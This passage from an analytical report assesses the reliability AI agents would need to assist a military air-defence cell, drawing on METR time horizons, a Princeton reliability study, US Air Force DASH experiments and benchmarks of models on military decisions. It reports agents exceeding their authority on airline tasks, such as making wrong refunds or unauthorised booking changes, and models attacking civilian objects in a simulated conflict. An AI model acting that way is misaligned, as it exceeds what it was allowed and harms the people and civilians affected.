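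Conditions can change the rate greatly. Norsk Luftvern's *Blue-on-Blue Air Defence Coordination Challenges* (2026), a commentary on friendly fire in Kuwait, suggests that separately bought radars and missile batteries may have lacked a shared picture. According to the commentary, the burden on each battery's operators becomes extreme when ballistic missiles, cruise missiles and friendly fighters fill the sky together. Although this is one writer's explanation and not the finding of an inquiry, a baseline from a quiet month would clearly not describe such a day.

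The fairest comparison would give the agent and the cell's own staff the same recorded tracks, including crowded ones. This could support the finishing target but could not settle the hazard target, because errors as rare as 1 in 15,000 will hardly ever appear in an affordable exercise with human staff. The agent and the staff could also perform equally well on average but fail in different ways. Ten copies of one agent might all make the same unusual mistake on the same morning, which is unlikely for ten duty officers in ten cells. Requiring the agent to match the staff is therefore useful as a minimum, alongside an absolute limit on hazards.

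### From step reliability to task reliability

If a task succeeds only when every step is right, and errors at different steps are independent, task reliability is the product of the step reliabilities:

R = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₁₀

Here R is the reliability of the whole task and each p is the reliability of one step. Ten steps at 99% each give 0.99^10, or 90.4%. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) uses the same formula and gets 36.6% for a hundred steps at 99%. For a ten-step task, the reliability required of each step is the tenth root of the target for the whole task, so a 99% target requires about 99.9% per step.

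| Reliability of each step | Reliability of ten steps | Tracks a day not fully right, out of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 59.9% | 201 |
| 99% | 90.4% | 48 |
| 99.9% | 99.0% | 5 |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 0.5 |

In a ten-step task, a buyer who wants 99% reliability for the whole task needs a per-step error rate about ten times lower than that of a supplier who advertises 99% per step. When some steps are less reliable than others, improving the weakest usually helps most. With nine steps at 99.9% and one at 95%, the whole task succeeds only 94.1% of the time, and most of the failures come from the weak step. Making the other nine steps perfect would raise the success rate only to 95%.

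The result does not depend on how finely somebody divides the job, provided the step figures are measured and not assumed. Splitting one step into two does not make the agent less reliable, because each half should fail less often than the whole. Analysts of human error have sometimes arrived at implausibly low error rates when they divided a job more finely, because they had not accounted for the links between the smaller pieces. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) keeps a collection of human error data with separate tables for dependency between tasks and for recovery from errors.

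### What a check adds

An agent may not be able to achieve 99.9% reliability on every step, so designers have a second program, another language model or a person check each result before the agent continues. These checks help less if they tend to make the same mistakes as the agent.

Let e be the agent's error rate on a step. Let s be the share of those errors that the agent and the check have in common, so that the check always misses them. Engineers call this common-cause failure. Let c be the share of the other errors that the check catches. The agent then corrects whatever the check catches, and the remaining error rate is

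e × (s + (1 − s) × (1 − c))

The first term in the brackets covers the shared errors, all of which remain. The second covers the other errors, and the check misses a fraction 1 − c of them. With e = 1%, c = 90% and no shared errors (s = 0), the remaining error is 0.1% per step and the whole task succeeds 99.0% of the time. If s rises to 30%, the remaining error is 0.37% per step and the task succeeds only 96.4% of the time.

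| Shared errors (s) | Remaining error per step | Reliability of ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.10% | 99.0% |
| 10% | 0.19% | 98.1% |
| 30% | 0.37% | 96.4% |
| 100% | 1.00% | 90.4% |

With s at 30%, improving the check so that it catches all of the unshared errors instead of 90% raises task reliability only from 96.4% to 97.0%. Halving s and leaving the check at 90% raises it to 97.7%. A buyer in this position would gain more from a different kind of check than from a better version of the same one.

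Adding more checks with the same blind spots runs into the same limit. Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, models a series of checks that must all accept an answer. Errors that pass the early checks tend to be ones that fool this kind of check, so each later check removes a smaller share of them. In one example, half of the answers are initially wrong and each check passes 30% of the wrong ones. If five checks were independent, about 0.24% of the accepted answers would be wrong. With a moderate correlation between the checks, the figure is 4.7%, about twenty times as high. Han also shows that if checks sometimes reject correct answers, adding more of them can eventually lower the reliability of the accepted answers. His results come from theory and synthetic data, so they show how large the error from assuming independence can be but don't measure it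 in any particular system.

Good evidence suggests that s is not zero. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors are correlated, more so when the models come from one developer, share a base architecture, or are individually accurate. Better models may therefore be worse at catching one another's mistakes. Han cites tests of 14 open models in which, on average, 64.5% of a model's own errors survived its own checking, although the models caught the same errors when someone else presented them. At that rate, an agent with 1% error per step that checked its own work would be 93.7% reliable over ten steps. Newer models may do better, but a buyer would need measurements to confirm it.

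Using a different model helps less if both models read the same data. *Engineering Reliable Commit Gates for Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes between repeating a check on the same line of evidence and getting evidence from a separate source. In the air-defence cell, two models from rival companies will both fail to recognise an airliner if the flight-plan database hasn't loaded its new departure time. A radio call to the pilot or a call to the civil control centre does not rely on that database.

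Testers who plant their own errors can easily overestimate how well a check works. Planted errors are unlikely to include those the agent and the check have in common, so the test measures c and leaves out s. Han recommends measuring on errors the agent has actually made. Until such measurements exist, *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) proposes treating checkers from one model family as highly correlated, up to the point where they always fail together. In the formula, that extreme means setting s to 100% and giving the check no credit. This will often be too pessimistic, but a supplier can provide data to challenge it.

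The hazard target allows few shared errors, meaning those that both the agent and the check miss. Suppose the unchecked agent makes a hazardous recommendation once in 1,000 tasks. Even if the check catches every error except the shared ones, reducing that rate to 1 in 15,000 requires that less than about 7% of the hazardous errors be shared.

### Where the product rule misleads

The product rule counts a task as failed after one wrong step, even if a later step corrects the mistake. Suppose each step has a 1% chance of introducing an error, and each later step has a 25% chance of finding and undoing it. After ten steps the file is correct 96.3% of the time, compared with 90.4% without repairs. Wang and colleagues use a fuller model in which an uncorrected error can also become irreversible. In their example of a hundred steps, raising the chance of repair from zero to 25% per step increases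 the share of runs that avoid irreversible failure from about 10% to about 60%.

Agents can complete very long tasks if enough errors are corrected along the way. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) split the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which discs move between pegs under fixed rules, into the smallest possible steps and corrected errors at each one. Without corrections, a 50% chance of finishing the million steps would have required an error rate below one in a million per step. But each move in the puzzle has one right answer that follows from a complete description of the board. An agent identifying an unknown aircraft has much less information, and several attempts may agree on the wrong identity.

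The evidence on repairs by ordinary agents is less encouraging. Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. A problem was flagged in 31% of runs, but no response fully removed the error. Because the study covered only failed runs, it doesn't establish how often agents repair their mistakes and succeed. A language model also annotated the runs, and no human checked its consistency. Still, the results are a reason for buyers not to count on repairs that the supplier hasn't demonstrated.

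Errors can also make later steps worse. Wang and colleagues cite a coding agent whose edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% after a failed edit. Harder tasks may explain part of that gap. In the air-defence cell, a wrong match at step three could lead the agent to look up another aircraft's flight plan and replies, even if it makes no further mistake. The task has already failed at step three, so this makes no difference to the finishing target, but it matters for the hazard target because the duty officer now receives a consistent file with several pieces of evidence that all come from one error.

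Some researchers conclude that tasks fail even faster than the product rule predicts. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of agent failures, suggests that this happens because agents rarely detect and undo early errors. But the product rule already assumes that nobody undoes errors, so the rate of new errors must also rise during the run. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) found that reliability fell faster than task length alone would predict. It attributes this to positive correlation between errors, meaning that they tend to occur together, and argues that such correlation makes failure exponentially more likely. That overstates the effect if the step figures are true averages for the conditions of the task, because ten steps that each fail 1% of the time cannot make more than 10% of tasks fail, whatever the correlation. A steeper fall in practice probably means that testers measured the steps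 under easier conditions than those the agent met late in a long run.

When successes at different steps are positively correlated, multiplying the average step reliabilities underestimates the chance of completing the whole task. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) proves that the product can be too high or too low even when the probability given for every step is accurate. In one of its examples, the product is one quarter but the true chance of success is zero, as would happen if two steps each worked half the time but never in the same run.

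For the air-defence cell, the most likely source of correlation is that some tracks are hard at every step. Suppose 450 of the day's 500 tracks are easy, with 99.9% reliability per step, and the other 50 are hard, with 90.9%. The average is 99% per step. Overall task reliability is about 93%, higher than the product rule's 90.4%, but reliability on the hard tracks is 38.5%. The hard tracks account for about 31 of the 35 failures. If an attack made all 500 tracks hard, more than 300 tasks a day would fail. A buyer should therefore set separate targets for crowded or degraded conditions, in addition to the average.

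Tasks can be linked in the same way. If step ten puts a wrong label into the shared picture, the agent may rely on it in the next twenty cases. Hazardous recommendations that average one a month could then all occur on a single day of the year, and the authority that accepted the average might not have accepted twelve in one day.

A query that fails once may work the second time, but an agent can't always tell whether the first attempt failed. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) studies cases in which a tool carries out an action but returns an error or no answer. An agent that retries may then repeat the action. In one test that Wang and colleagues cite, simple retries after a lost confirmation duplicated outside effects in 53% of trials. At step ten, a duplicate could put a second, non-existent aircraft into the picture. The paper's remedy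 is to check whether the action has already taken effect before repeating it.

That check takes time too. If each step takes eight seconds, ten steps take 80, and an officer with two minutes has 40 seconds left to read the draft. Five eight-second retries would use up those 40 seconds. A step's reliability figure should therefore come with limits on the number of attempts and the time they take, and the agent should hand over the case while the officer still has time to work on it.

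## How reliably current agents perform in published tests

Published tests of general-purpose agents mostly report the length of task an agent can complete 50% or 80% of the time. The air-defence cell needs much higher reliability, perhaps 99% of tracks finished correctly and no more than one hazardous recommendation in 15,000. No published result appears to show that a general-purpose agent meets either requirement. The tests still help a buyer because they show how success falls as tasks get longer and how much an agent's results vary when it repeats a task.

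### METR's time horizon

The most widely cited measure is the time horizon, which METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long a skilled person needs for the same work. A 16-hour horizon therefore refers to 16 hours of human work, not to how long an agent can work alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a regularly updated page of results.

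METR first pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks against the clock, and averages the times of those who succeed. If it has no usable times for a task, it relies on an estimate. Each agent then attempts each task several times, and a program marks every attempt as a pass or a fail. From these marks METR fits a curve for the agent's chance of success, p:

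p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the task length, h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve gives an 80% success rate.

Claude Opus 4.5, which the US company Anthropic released in late 2025, had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes on METR's older set of tasks. An organisation that wanted it to succeed four times in five instead of half the time would have had to give it tasks less than a tenth as long. For Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 Anthropic model, METR put the 50% horizon at 16 hours or more and the 80% horizon at 3 hours 6 minutes.

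These figures are rough. In a January note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) reported a 95% confidence interval of 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes for the estimate of 4 hours 49 minutes. A week later METR (2026) enlarged the task set from 170 to 228 tasks, which raised the estimate to 5 hours 20 minutes and narrowed the interval to roughly 3 to 12 hours. But only 31 of the 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for just five of those. METR now warns on its results page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

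In a March analysis, METR (2026) concluded that about 80% of the estimated human completion times are within a factor of four of the true times. The longest tasks probably take people less time than their labels state, which would inflate the horizons of the best models. A few tasks can also change a result substantially. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours on the full set but 7 hours 11 minutes on the tasks METR has kept private, almost entirely because it did well on a few public optimisation problems. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an independent reanalysis, found that counting people's failed attempts raises horizons by 28% to 47%.

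### Extrapolating from 50% to 99%

METR does not publish 99% horizons, so a buyer may be tempted to calculate one. The simplest assumption is that an agent is equally likely to fail in every minute of a task, again counted in human time. Its chance of finishing a task of length t is then

P = e^(−λt)

where λ is the failure rate per minute. The 50% horizon is 0.693/λ and the 99% horizon is 0.01005/λ, so the 99% horizon is always about 1.45% of the 50% horizon. For Mythos Preview, 16 hours becomes about 14 minutes.

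Under the same assumption, the 80% horizon would be about 32% of the 50% horizon, which can be checked against METR's results. The table uses 16 hours for Mythos Preview's 50% horizon, though the true value may be higher. The last row extends METR's curve, with β calculated from METR's 50% and 80% figures.

| | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon, METR's estimate | 4 h 49 min | At least 16 h |
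| 80% horizon, METR's estimate | 27 min | 3 h 6 min |
| 80% horizon at a constant failure rate | 1 h 33 min | 5 h 9 min |
| 99% horizon at a constant failure rate | 4 min | 14 min |
| 99% horizon on METR's curve | 7 seconds | 4 min |

Opus 4.5's success rate falls faster as tasks get longer than it would if its failure rate were constant. A constant failure rate would put its 80% horizon (the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time) at 93 minutes, but METR's estimate was less than a third of that.

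Some of this difference may come from the curve and not the agent. Models occasionally fail very easy tasks, and METR found that those failures flatten its curve considerably, which lowers the 80% horizon and raises the 50% one. When METR changed Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task under 15 minutes, the 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours, and the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Other reasonable curves raise recent models' 80% horizons by up to 100% and lower their 50% horizons by up to 35%. If both of Opus 4.5's horizons changed by the full amount, its 80% horizon would be 54 minutes against a prediction of 60, and most of the gap would disappear. Its 27-minute figure also predates METR's March correction of a statistical penalty that had slightly flattened every curve.

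For the air-defence cell, though, failures on easy tasks matter most. A person can quickly copy a position from a report or look up a flight plan, but the agent has to do such tasks correctly 500 times a day. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) refitted the results of 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks with a more flexible curve. He found that tasks that take a person 30 minutes are hardly any harder for the systems than tasks that take about 2. If the failure rate per minute of human time were constant, cutting a job from 30 minutes to 2 would remove more than nine-tenths of the failures. On Fithian's curve it would remove few of them, so a buyer can't assume that agents are reliable on short tasks.

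Extrapolation is even less useful for the hazard target. If its failure rate were constant, Mythos Preview would fail once in 15,000 tries on tasks that take a person just under six seconds. On METR's curve, it would fail that rarely only on tasks that take less than one second. Nobody has tested either prediction. METR estimates that testers would need about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths to measure even a 99% horizon, and far fewer than 1% of those tasks could contain errors. METR's whole set has 228 tasks.

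Success rates may also have a ceiling, however short the task is. One of the alternative curves in METR's March analysis caps success at 99.5%, a value loosely based on how often people make mistakes on trivial jobs. An agent with that cap would fail at least 75 times in 15,000. The time horizon also doesn't distinguish hazardous failures from unfinished tasks.

### Repeating the same task

A 50% success rate can describe very different agents. METR gives the example of GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, which it tested on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks and failed every time on another third. On the rest, it succeeded in some runs and failed in others.

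Researchers measure this run-to-run variation with pass^k, the probability that all of k attempts at a task succeed. If attempts are independent and each has the same probability p of success, pass^k equals p^k. An agent that succeeds on 90% of attempts would therefore succeed on all of eight attempts only 43% of the time. Suppliers may prefer to quote pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, which for the same agent and eight attempts is almost 100%. Pass@k suits a programmer who can run an agent eight times and keep the version that works, but not a duty officer, who has no quick way to tell which of eight different recommendations is right.

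Suppose two agents each complete 90% of a test set. The first always succeeds on nine-tenths of the tasks and always fails on the rest, so its average pass^8 (the chance of succeeding in all eight attempts at a task) is 90%. The second has a 90% chance of succeeding in each attempt at any task, so its pass^8 is 43%. If testers can find out what the first agent's failures have in common, such as helicopters flying low, the cell can keep those tracks away from it. The cell can't do this with the second agent, which could fail on any track. However, an enemy can exploit the first agent more easily because its failures are predictable.

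### Reliability against capability

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University asked in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) whether agents have become more reliable as they have become more capable. They tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They divided reliability into four dimensions with a total of 12 measures, drawing on aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries.

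| Dimension | What it covers | How the group tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs give the same result, by a similar route and at a similar cost | Five runs of every task |
| Robustness | Whether the agent copes with broken tools, new data formats and reworded instructions | Faults injected at a rate of 20%, altered formats, five rewordings of each task |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results | A score from 0 to 100 that the agent gives after each task |
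| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the results are | A language model reviews the record of each run |

The tasks came from two existing tests. GAIA has 165 questions that require a general assistant to search the web, work with files and reason through several steps. In τ-bench, the agent acts as an airline's customer-service clerk, talking to a simulated customer, looking up bookings and making refunds or changes. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks, because earlier reviewers had found wrong answer keys or ambiguous instructions in the other 24. With that many faults, the full set of 50 could not confirm 99% reliability, however good the agent was.

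Across the 24 months of releases, accuracy rose steadily, but overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on the airline tasks and barely visible ones on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that the narrow choice of actions in the airline test may make it easier for agents to behave consistently. If so, the air-defence cell would benefit, provided its agent has a short list of tools and a fixed set of permitted outputs.

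Consistency was the weakest area. The group scored each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeeded. An agent that succeeds in all five runs scores 1, four successes give 0.36, and three give 0.04. An agent that fails all five runs also scores 1, so a buyer needs the accuracy figure to interpret a consistency score. Scores were low across all the models, even though the group turned off deliberate randomness in the models' output wherever the supplier allowed it. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action in each run but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to solve a task. The conference version of the paper corrects a mistake in how an earlier draft calculated this measure.

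In the robustness tests, most models recovered well from timeouts and error messages, but several did markedly worse on GAIA when the group reworded the question without changing its meaning. Reports of unknown aircraft come from many people who phrase them differently, so this weakness could affect the cell from the first step.

Newer models, especially Anthropic's, gave confidence scores that matched their average success more closely. The scores also generally became better at separating correct from incorrect results on the airline tasks, but not on GAIA, where some of the latest models did worse than older ones. If an air-defence agent were right on 90% of the day's 500 tracks and reported 90% confidence on every track, its confidence would be accurate on average but would not help the duty officer find the 50 wrong ones.

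The clearest progress was in safety. The most capable recent models broke far fewer rules on the airline tasks, and serious violations were rare. The most common fault was a wrong charge or refund. The rules also covered scope violations, such as changing a booking without authority. But each model did 26 tasks five times, or only 130 runs, so a fault that occurs once in 15,000 tasks would almost certainly not appear. The reviewer was also a language model, which makes mistakes too.

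Other researchers could reasonably choose different measures or weight them differently. Rabanser and colleagues also used only one agent design for each test, and a better design might have made the same models more reliable. Still, consistency did not improve across three companies' models, so it is hard to blame any single supplier.

### What carries over to military staff work

The clerk agent in the airline test looks up a record, consults a written policy and decides whether a change is allowed, much as the air-defence agent looks up a track, retrieves the rules of engagement and drafts a recommendation. Models from all three companies varied from run to run and were sensitive to wording, so a buyer should expect the same of a military agent built on such models until the supplier demonstrates otherwise.

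The success rates in METR's tests do not carry over to military tasks. METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic marking. Agents did worse on its messier tasks, and METR reports that their performance drops substantially when all of the work is marked, not only what a program can check. A recommendation to a duty officer could pass an automatic check on the aircraft's identity and still omit a fact that would have made the officer wait.

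Performance also varies greatly with the kind of work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to areas such as self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs. METR reports that horizons for mathematics were similar to those for software, but horizons for operating a computer by looking at its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because the models perceived images poorly. Newer models may have narrowed that gap, but an agent that has to read tracks off a radar display could still perform far worse than the same agent receiving them as text, and a supplier's results with text would not reveal the problem.

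The injected faults in the Princeton study were also easier to notice than many the cell would face. An agent can see from a timeout or an error message that something is wrong, whereas a jammed or deceived radar may return a believable position without warning. Rabanser and colleagues did not test deliberate attacks. METR's runs are independent of one another, but an agent in service may inherit notes from the previous watch. Richard and colleagues point out that an agent with such a memory is not the same test article from one week to the next, even if nobody has announced a change.

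An agent built for the cell's job may do much better than these general tests imply. It handles one kind of task with known tools, while GAIA's questions range over the whole web. Engineers can also replace several of its steps with ordinary software and test the rest on recorded tracks. Trials on military tasks, such as the US Air Force's, are a closer guide to how it would perform.

### Whether progress will close the gap

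The argument for waiting is that the time horizon has grown quickly. METR estimates that it doubled about every 196 days from 2019 to 2025 and every 89 days from 2024 onward. The trend is more certain than any single model's result. In every variation of ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, the doubling time changed by less than 10%. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend, because the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar speeds. If the 99% horizon were 14 minutes and doubled every four months, it would pass 50 minutes within eight months.

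The same reasoning applies to a task of fixed length. If an agent's failure rate is constant throughout the task, each doubling of its horizon halves its chance of failure. An agent that makes a hazardous error on 1% of tracks would need a little over seven doublings, or about two and a half years, to reach 1 in 15,000.

Development may even be speeding up. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal research and found that the company's models' scores on a capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR attributed most of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of its own AI. Later in November, METR published its latest measurements, which used longer and more open-ended tasks, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and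 colleagues, 2026).

According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but progress is slower on work that requires judgement, where models remain weaker than at coding. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model intensively on tasks that a program can mark, such as code and mathematics, but training is harder when success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. Proposing an identity from incomplete evidence is harder to mark than matching a track to a flight plan, and it is one of the steps where the cell most needs to avoid errors.

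Evidence from everyday use is less encouraging than the benchmarks. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares forecasts based on METR's data with figures OpenAI and Google released about their own researchers' work. Agents at Google reached 80% success only on tasks of about nine minutes. At OpenAI the figure was about 16 minutes, after Naam adjusted it upwards for ambiguous or impossible requests. Benchmark-based estimates were 41 and 33 times longer. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than the METR trend would predict.

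The comparison exaggerates the gap somewhat. Naam extrapolated his benchmark estimates from a general capability score rather than taking them from METR's measurements. METR also times people who are new to a task, and Naam notes that an expert who knows the work could be up to ten times faster. But dividing his ratios by ten still leaves a three- or fourfold gap. A duty officer is an expert doing familiar work, so the figures from inside the companies are probably a better guide for the cell than METR's.

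Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability needs separate work unless a model is always right. A model that is always right is also perfectly consistent, but two equally accurate models that make mistakes can fail in very different ways. The study's results go up to mid-2026, and newer models may be more consistent. But consistency improved little over two years of rising accuracy, so a buyer who is counting on a newer model to be more consistent should ask for repeated runs of it on the cell's own tasks.

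Agents could plausibly improve enough to meet the 99% finishing target for ordinary tracks. The estimate of two and a half years to meet the hazard target is less certain, because it assumed a starting rate of 1%, and no published test has measured how often an agent makes hazardous recommendations in an air-defence cell.

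## What military trials and operations have shown

The public tests closest to the air-defence cell's work are a series of US Air Force experiments that began in 2025. They show that software can draft options much faster than staff, but they don't show how often a draft contains a dangerous error. The public record of the 2026 air campaign against Iran, in which American staff used a language model to help choose targets, doesn't show the rate of dangerous errors either.

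The Air Force calls the experiments Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. During each two-week experiment in Las Vegas, software companies and a team of Air Force coders write tools with battle managers nearby, and the battle managers then use the tools in a simulated conflict. The Air Force has divided command and control into 52 choices, according to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*, and each of the first three experiments covered one of them. All of the tools proposed options, and people chose among them.

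### The first two experiments

In April 2025, four companies and Air Force coders built tools for American and Canadian battle managers. The software had to work out which actions towards a given unit or object, such as attacking, rescuing or resupplying it, were possible, permissible and desirable. Henley (2025) reports in an official release, *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*, that the battle managers worked through one scenario without the tools and then a similar one with them. Average decision time fell to one-seventh. The software responded to more than twice as many problems as the staff had alone and produced three times as many valid solutions. Because the unaided run came first, practice may explain some of the gain.

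Colonel Christopher Cannon, who led the programme, said the machines' errors were "on par with human error", but he gave no error rate for machines or humans. According to Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment*, the tools used AI agents that took on specific tasks unprompted. The Air Force told the outlet that it wanted an AI staff officer to draft plans, not an AI commander to order the use of force.

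For DASH 2, in July 2025, six companies and the Air Force team built tools that took an identified target and ranked the weapon systems available to attack it. Accounts of the tools' speed differ. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* reports recommendations in under ten seconds and 30 times as many options as teams without software produced. Colonel John Ohlund, Cannon's successor, told DefenseScoop that recommendations came 16 times faster. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), Major General Robert Claude says that the software generated ten options in about eight seconds, while staff took 16 minutes to produce three, which makes the software 120 times faster for the whole set and 400 times faster per option. Ohlund's figure may include the time people spent choosing, but the Air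 Force hasn't explained the difference.

Accounts of the software's accuracy vary. The Department of War says it is on par with human performance, and that in one case a single change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. General Claude said that the options "weren't necessarily completely viable". In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he gave the example of a tool that proposed a weapon with an infrared sensor without allowing for cloud. Captain Steven Mohan, one of the battle managers, told DefenseScoop that tools also gave inaccurate results or failed to recognise a message.

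### The 97% result

British battle managers joined the Americans and Canadians for DASH 3 in September 2025. The tools had to produce complete courses of action for problems ranging from planning an airstrike to protecting a disabled Navy vessel. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that the software took less than a minute and that 97% of the best tool's options were viable and tactically valid. Staff took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their options met that standard. Ohlund said his team observed no hallucinations (information a language model makes up).

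The comparison favoured the software in several ways, Ohlund told Breaking Defense (*Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*, 2026). The organisers deliberately took the staff outside their normal training and gave them an hour to solve the problems. One participant, an enlisted airman with two years' training, had no experience with electronic warfare. Staff also worked with unclassified approximations of their usual networks and data. Both sides received about 20 pages of briefing documents, which people tended to forget under pressure. But the company behind the 97% tool had first reworked every spreadsheet and translated the written guidance into a form its software could use, which a duty officer with two minutes to spare couldn't do for an incoming report.

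The 48% therefore does not show how well a trained staff does familiar work, which a buyer would need to know to require an agent to match its own staff. The 97% also may not hold in bad weather, the condition in General Claude's example from DASH 2. The simulation could not fully represent weather, so people added effects such as airfield closures by hand. Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use.

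It's also unclear how much of this evidence concerns language models. Henley mentions them as a possible source of hallucinations, but the Air Force has not named the companies or described their software. The best tool could have been mostly conventional planning code, and its score would then be weak evidence about an agent built around a language model.

### How officials could report both success and error

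Ohlund's enthusiasm and General Claude's caution are compatible because a tool can match human accuracy and still produce many bad options. Half of the staff's options failed in DASH 3. A tool with the same error rate would also be wrong half the time, and it would make more errors in total if it produced more options. In DASH 2, two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions for about 20 problems, or roughly 300 per problem. If 70% of a tool's 300 options were valid, a commander would have 210 usable options and 90 unusable ones.

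People also used "hallucination" to mean different things. Henley defines it as an incorrect or irrelevant output. That definition would seem to cover the 3% of options that failed, so Ohlund probably meant invented facts. The War Zone used the word in its headline, although the tool in General Claude's example had overlooked the cloud rather than made something up.

The Air Force has not published how many options the 97% is based on. If the tool produced 33 options and one failed, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 84% to almost 100%. With 3,000 options and 90 failures, the range would narrow to between 96% and 98%, but only if the options were independent. Hundreds of options for the same problem would not be independent, because one misread line in the briefing could spoil all of them. The number of separate problems therefore matters more than the number of options.

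Reporting only the best tool also inflates the result. If all seven teams had equally good tools with a true rate of 90%, and each tool produced 33 options, the chance of at least one scoring 97% by luck would be about two in three. A fair estimate would require the results of all seven, or a second test of the winner on new problems.

Henley does not explain who judged the options, what "viable and tactically valid" meant, or whether the judges knew which options came from software. The Air Force also did not separate plans that would merely fail from plans that would hit the wrong people. These results are therefore not enough to calculate a rate of hazardous failure, or to tell whether the tools' highest-ranked options were better than the rest, though those are the ones a hurried officer would read.

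### Three tools in a row

The Air Force counts 13 steps in developing an executable plan, one of which is generating courses of action. If every step were 97% reliable and errors were independent, only 67% of plans would be free of errors. If there were only three steps, 91% would be.

In May 2026 the Air Force ran its first test of three tools in sequence, called MASH. One tool recommended actions, another ranked the means available for each, and the last added the supporting forces (Henley, 2026, *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*). The tools came from different companies, and an orchestrator written by the Air Force Research Laboratory passed data between them. The test is closer to the air-defence agent's work than the earlier experiments were, because a wrong result from the first tool becomes the input of the next.

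Captain Adam Sochia, a battle manager, said that his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking and could do five or six in that time with the software. His account is encouraging, but it is one officer's impression and includes no error rate. In July Ohlund told DefenseScoop that analysis of the data was still under way and that early trends showed much faster decisions (*Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*). For another DASH that month, *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* (Edwards, 2026) reports findings about workload and cooperation between Air Force and Space Force staff.

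### Published tests of language models on military decisions

Academic researchers have tested language models more directly and have examined legal compliance, which the Air Force's published figures don't cover. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) had models act as agents in a simulated conflict lasting several turns. It measured how often they attacked civilian objects and objects with both civilian and military uses, and how much civilian harm they tolerated. All the models attacked civilian objects, with breach rates from 16.7% to 66.7%.

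These rates are far too high for any military use, but they don't predict how often the air-defence agent would make a hazardous recommendation. The models in the simulation chose what to attack, while the air-defence agent has to identify one aircraft and draft advice about it. They were also off-the-shelf models from 2025 or earlier, without the restrictions a military supplier would presumably add. The difference in rates between models matters more to a buyer. The paper argues that choosing a model also means choosing a level of legal and moral risk. If so, a supplier that replaces the model inside an agent may change that risk even if it changes nothing else.

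*WARBENCH* (2026) tested nine leading models on military decisions, including their compliance with the law. It also examined the effects of degraded information and of quantisation, which means storing a model's numerical values less precisely so that it can run on smaller computers. The paper reports severe gaps that earlier tests had missed, and warns that a model that scores well in a data centre with perfect information may fail on field hardware. A buyer who will run a compressed model on a vehicle should therefore not accept test results from the full version.

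In *ARMOR 2025*, Johns, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested models on the law of war, the rules of engagement and the Pentagon's ethics regulation, and found what they call critical gaps. They scored refusals as well as accuracy. A model that refuses to discuss an attack may be behaving as its maker intended, but in the air-defence cell it would leave the duty officer with an unfinished file. Like the other two papers, this one tests models rather than a finished military product, but a buyer could put the same kind of questions to a supplier's agent.

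### Claude and Maven in the Iran campaign

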